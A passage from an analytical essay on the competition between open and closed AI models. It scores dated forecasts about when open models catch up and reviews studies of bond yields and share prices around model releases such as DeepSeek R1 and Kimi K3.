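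Other differences favour open models. A rival to Windows had to rebuild a huge program and then persuade other companies to write software for it, which is largely why desktop Linux stayed small. Developers of open models can approximate a closed model using published research and the closed model's outputs, and customers can often switch easily because any model takes in text and returns text. Taboga mentions Lindy, a start-up that reportedly moved all of its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

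Not every company could do that so easily, because a finished product may depend on how one model uses tools, follows prompts and fails. Ramakrishnan suggests measuring the work of switching in engineer-weeks. A company that has never made this estimate doesn't really know whether it could switch.

An agent's harness could become the part that customers can't easily replace, as Google's services are on Android. In May 2026, an outside company's harness running an Anthropic model beat Anthropic's own Claude Code by 21.8 points on a test of command-line work. Eight weeks later, the leading harnesses were within about three points of each other because closed developers had copied the techniques. At that point, no open model was in the test's verified top tier. Harness techniques evidently spread fast, so a lasting lead from the harness alone is less likely, but closed developers adopted them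 first.

### Forecasts with dates on them

Dborin extrapolated a trend in which open models would catch up with closed ones on 3 December 2026, but on that date the best open model was still about three months behind. The trend had come largely from coding, where the lag had shrunk from 15 months to one or two, while on most other tests it had grown moderately. Dborin's average lag of just under five months was closer, overestimating the lag on the general index by less than two months. Assuming no change was therefore more accurate than extending the trend, though a single date is a small test.

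The equilibrium Aubakirova and colleagues saw on OpenRouter in late 2025 didn't last either. Open models' share of tokens more than doubled within a year.

Karpathy's forecast that open models would reach the March 2026 frontier by the end of the year did better. In effect, he was betting that the lag would stay below about nine months. In July, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on the general index, so by that measure it had already passed the March frontier. On the private tests with the longest lags, of eight to ten months, open models would reach that frontier between late November and January.

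Lambert's mid-2026 list in Interconnects is longer and harder to score, since most of the bets have no date.

| Lambert's bet | When to judge it | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open developers keep pace on established benchmarks | Now | Right so far |
| Open models gain share of the API market through repetitive automation | Now | Right about share on routers, but no data on how repetitive the work was |
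| Stronger closed models bring new calls to keep open equivalents off the market | Now | Partly right: OpenAI and Anthropic argued for restrictions in July, on national security grounds |
| New ways of funding open models appear | No date | Perhaps: industrial companies that could use cheap AI bought into DeepSeek |
| Chinese developers have funding trouble first, possibly by late 2026 | Late 2026, with effects on models three to nine months later | No sign yet; several raised more than they had sought |
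| The United States starts to regain ground in the adoption of open models | From early 2027 | Open |
| Changes to distillation do not decide the balance | Mid-2027 | Open |
| American closed developers draw clearly ahead | No date | Not yet |
| Governments can't enforce a ban on open models | If one tries | Untested |

Lambert's bets that have come true mostly extended trends already under way in the spring, so they are little evidence of how well he can predict a turning point. His bet on American open models is the most useful to watch because it predicts a reversal. If Amazon's Ergo, Nvidia's Nemotron and Reflection AI's Beam have not reduced the Chinese lead among the most-used open models by late 2027, he was probably wrong, or at least early.

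In July, Ramakrishnan forecast that closed models would most likely keep the frontier while open ones became the default for stable, high-volume work. He would doubt this if AISI's next measurement showed open models lagging closed ones by more than four to seven months. That measurement is a fair test of hacking skills but a less direct test of his forecast, because a company sorting invoices doesn't need a model that can break into a network.

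### Bond yields around model releases

Investors have money at stake, so their reactions to new models might contain a forecast. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, looked for one in the yields on US Treasury bonds, which are the interest rates that buyers earn. In theory, people who expect AI to make them far richer, or to kill them, have less reason to save, so long-term yields should rise. An earlier study by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found instead that long-term yields fell around major releases. Almost all the models in that study were closed.

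Björkegren added open models, which gave 47 releases between late 2022 and 2025, of which 23 were open and 24 closed. He followed yields from 15 business days before each release to 15 days after it. His model of the change in a yield on day t is

Δy_t = Σ α_s + Σ β_s + μ + ε_t

α_s is the average effect of being s days from an open release, and β_s is the same for a closed one. μ is the ordinary daily trend, and ε_t is everything else. The sums run over every release whose window includes day t. The sum of α_s from day −15 to day 15 is the total movement around an open release.

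Yields on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around releases of closed models and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around releases of open ones. A rise of 0.15 points would cut the price of a new 30-year bond by roughly 2.5%. The effect was close to zero when Björkegren pooled all the releases. Corporate bonds showed a similar pattern, and inflation-protected Treasuries a weaker one.

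The difference between open and closed releases held up in most of his checks, which included using shorter and longer windows, leaving out some releases and comparing with randomly chosen dates. The rise around open releases was less certain, and in several checks he could hardly tell it from the ordinary trend. He also tested other explanations for the pattern, but the models' scores, their distance from the frontier and, among open models, whether the developer was Chinese made no consistent difference.

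The results are hard to accept as causal, mostly because of their size. If each of the 24 closed releases lowered the 30-year yield by 13 to 18 basis points, together they would have lowered it by between three and more than four percentage points, when long-term yields averaged around 4.25%. The open releases would have cancelled out most of that. The windows also overlap heavily, since 47 windows of 31 trading days fall in a period of about 700. Two were open on an average day, and separating their effects requires assuming that they simply add up.

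Björkegren offers several explanations. Open models might lead more kinds of firms to borrow and invest, or investors might link them with faster growth or greater danger. Release dates might also coincide with other news. Even if investors were reacting to openness, yields reflect expectations about the whole economy, so they wouldn't show which models investors expect people to use. The sample also omits Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax, and it ends before open models accounted for most tokens on routers.

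### Share prices after DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Taboga compared share prices after two Chinese open-weight releases, R1 in January 2025 and K3 in July 2026. He measured the change between the closing prices on the first and last days of each window, which covered one trading day for R1, because of a weekend, and two for K3.

| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
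| Nasdaq 100 index | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| OpenAI (futures) | No data | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (futures) | No data | −1.8% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | No data | −17.1% |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | No data | −35.1% |

The Nasdaq 100 fell by almost the same amount after the releases of R1 and K3, but different companies took the largest losses. R1 cost $2.19 per million output tokens when OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview, and DeepSeek claimed to have trained it very cheaply. Taboga thinks investors concluded that AI would need fewer chips. Moonshot made no such claim about K3 and priced it close to closed models. Running Artificial Analysis's full set of tests cost $2,437 with K3, 29% less than with GPT-5.6 Sol but more than three times as much as with Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Taboga thinks the July losses were a reaction to a new competitor at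 an existing price, which hurt developers with little else to sell. Shares in Alibaba and Tencent, which also publish strong open models but have large other businesses, barely moved.

Taboga warns against treating any of this as cause and effect. Both windows fell in earnings season, and in July chip shares were already being repriced and the war between the United States and Iran had escalated again. The OpenAI and Anthropic figures come from thinly traded futures on cryptocurrency exchanges. Still, a 35% fall in two days is hard to attribute to general bad news when the Nasdaq lost 3%. The fall suggests investors saw K3 as a bigger threat to other open-weight developers than to closed ones. That matters for premise 3, because Z.ai and MiniMax have no other large business to pay for their next models.

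Share prices are a poor guide to usage because they depend on expected profit. If the price of a token falls by 90%, usage has to grow tenfold to keep spending level, so investors who expected usage to grow fivefold would still sell. Investors also underestimated chip demand in January 2025. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to $82 billion a year later.

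A shortage of computing power can also make usage differ from what investors expect. Within days of K3's launch, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because it didn't have enough to serve them.
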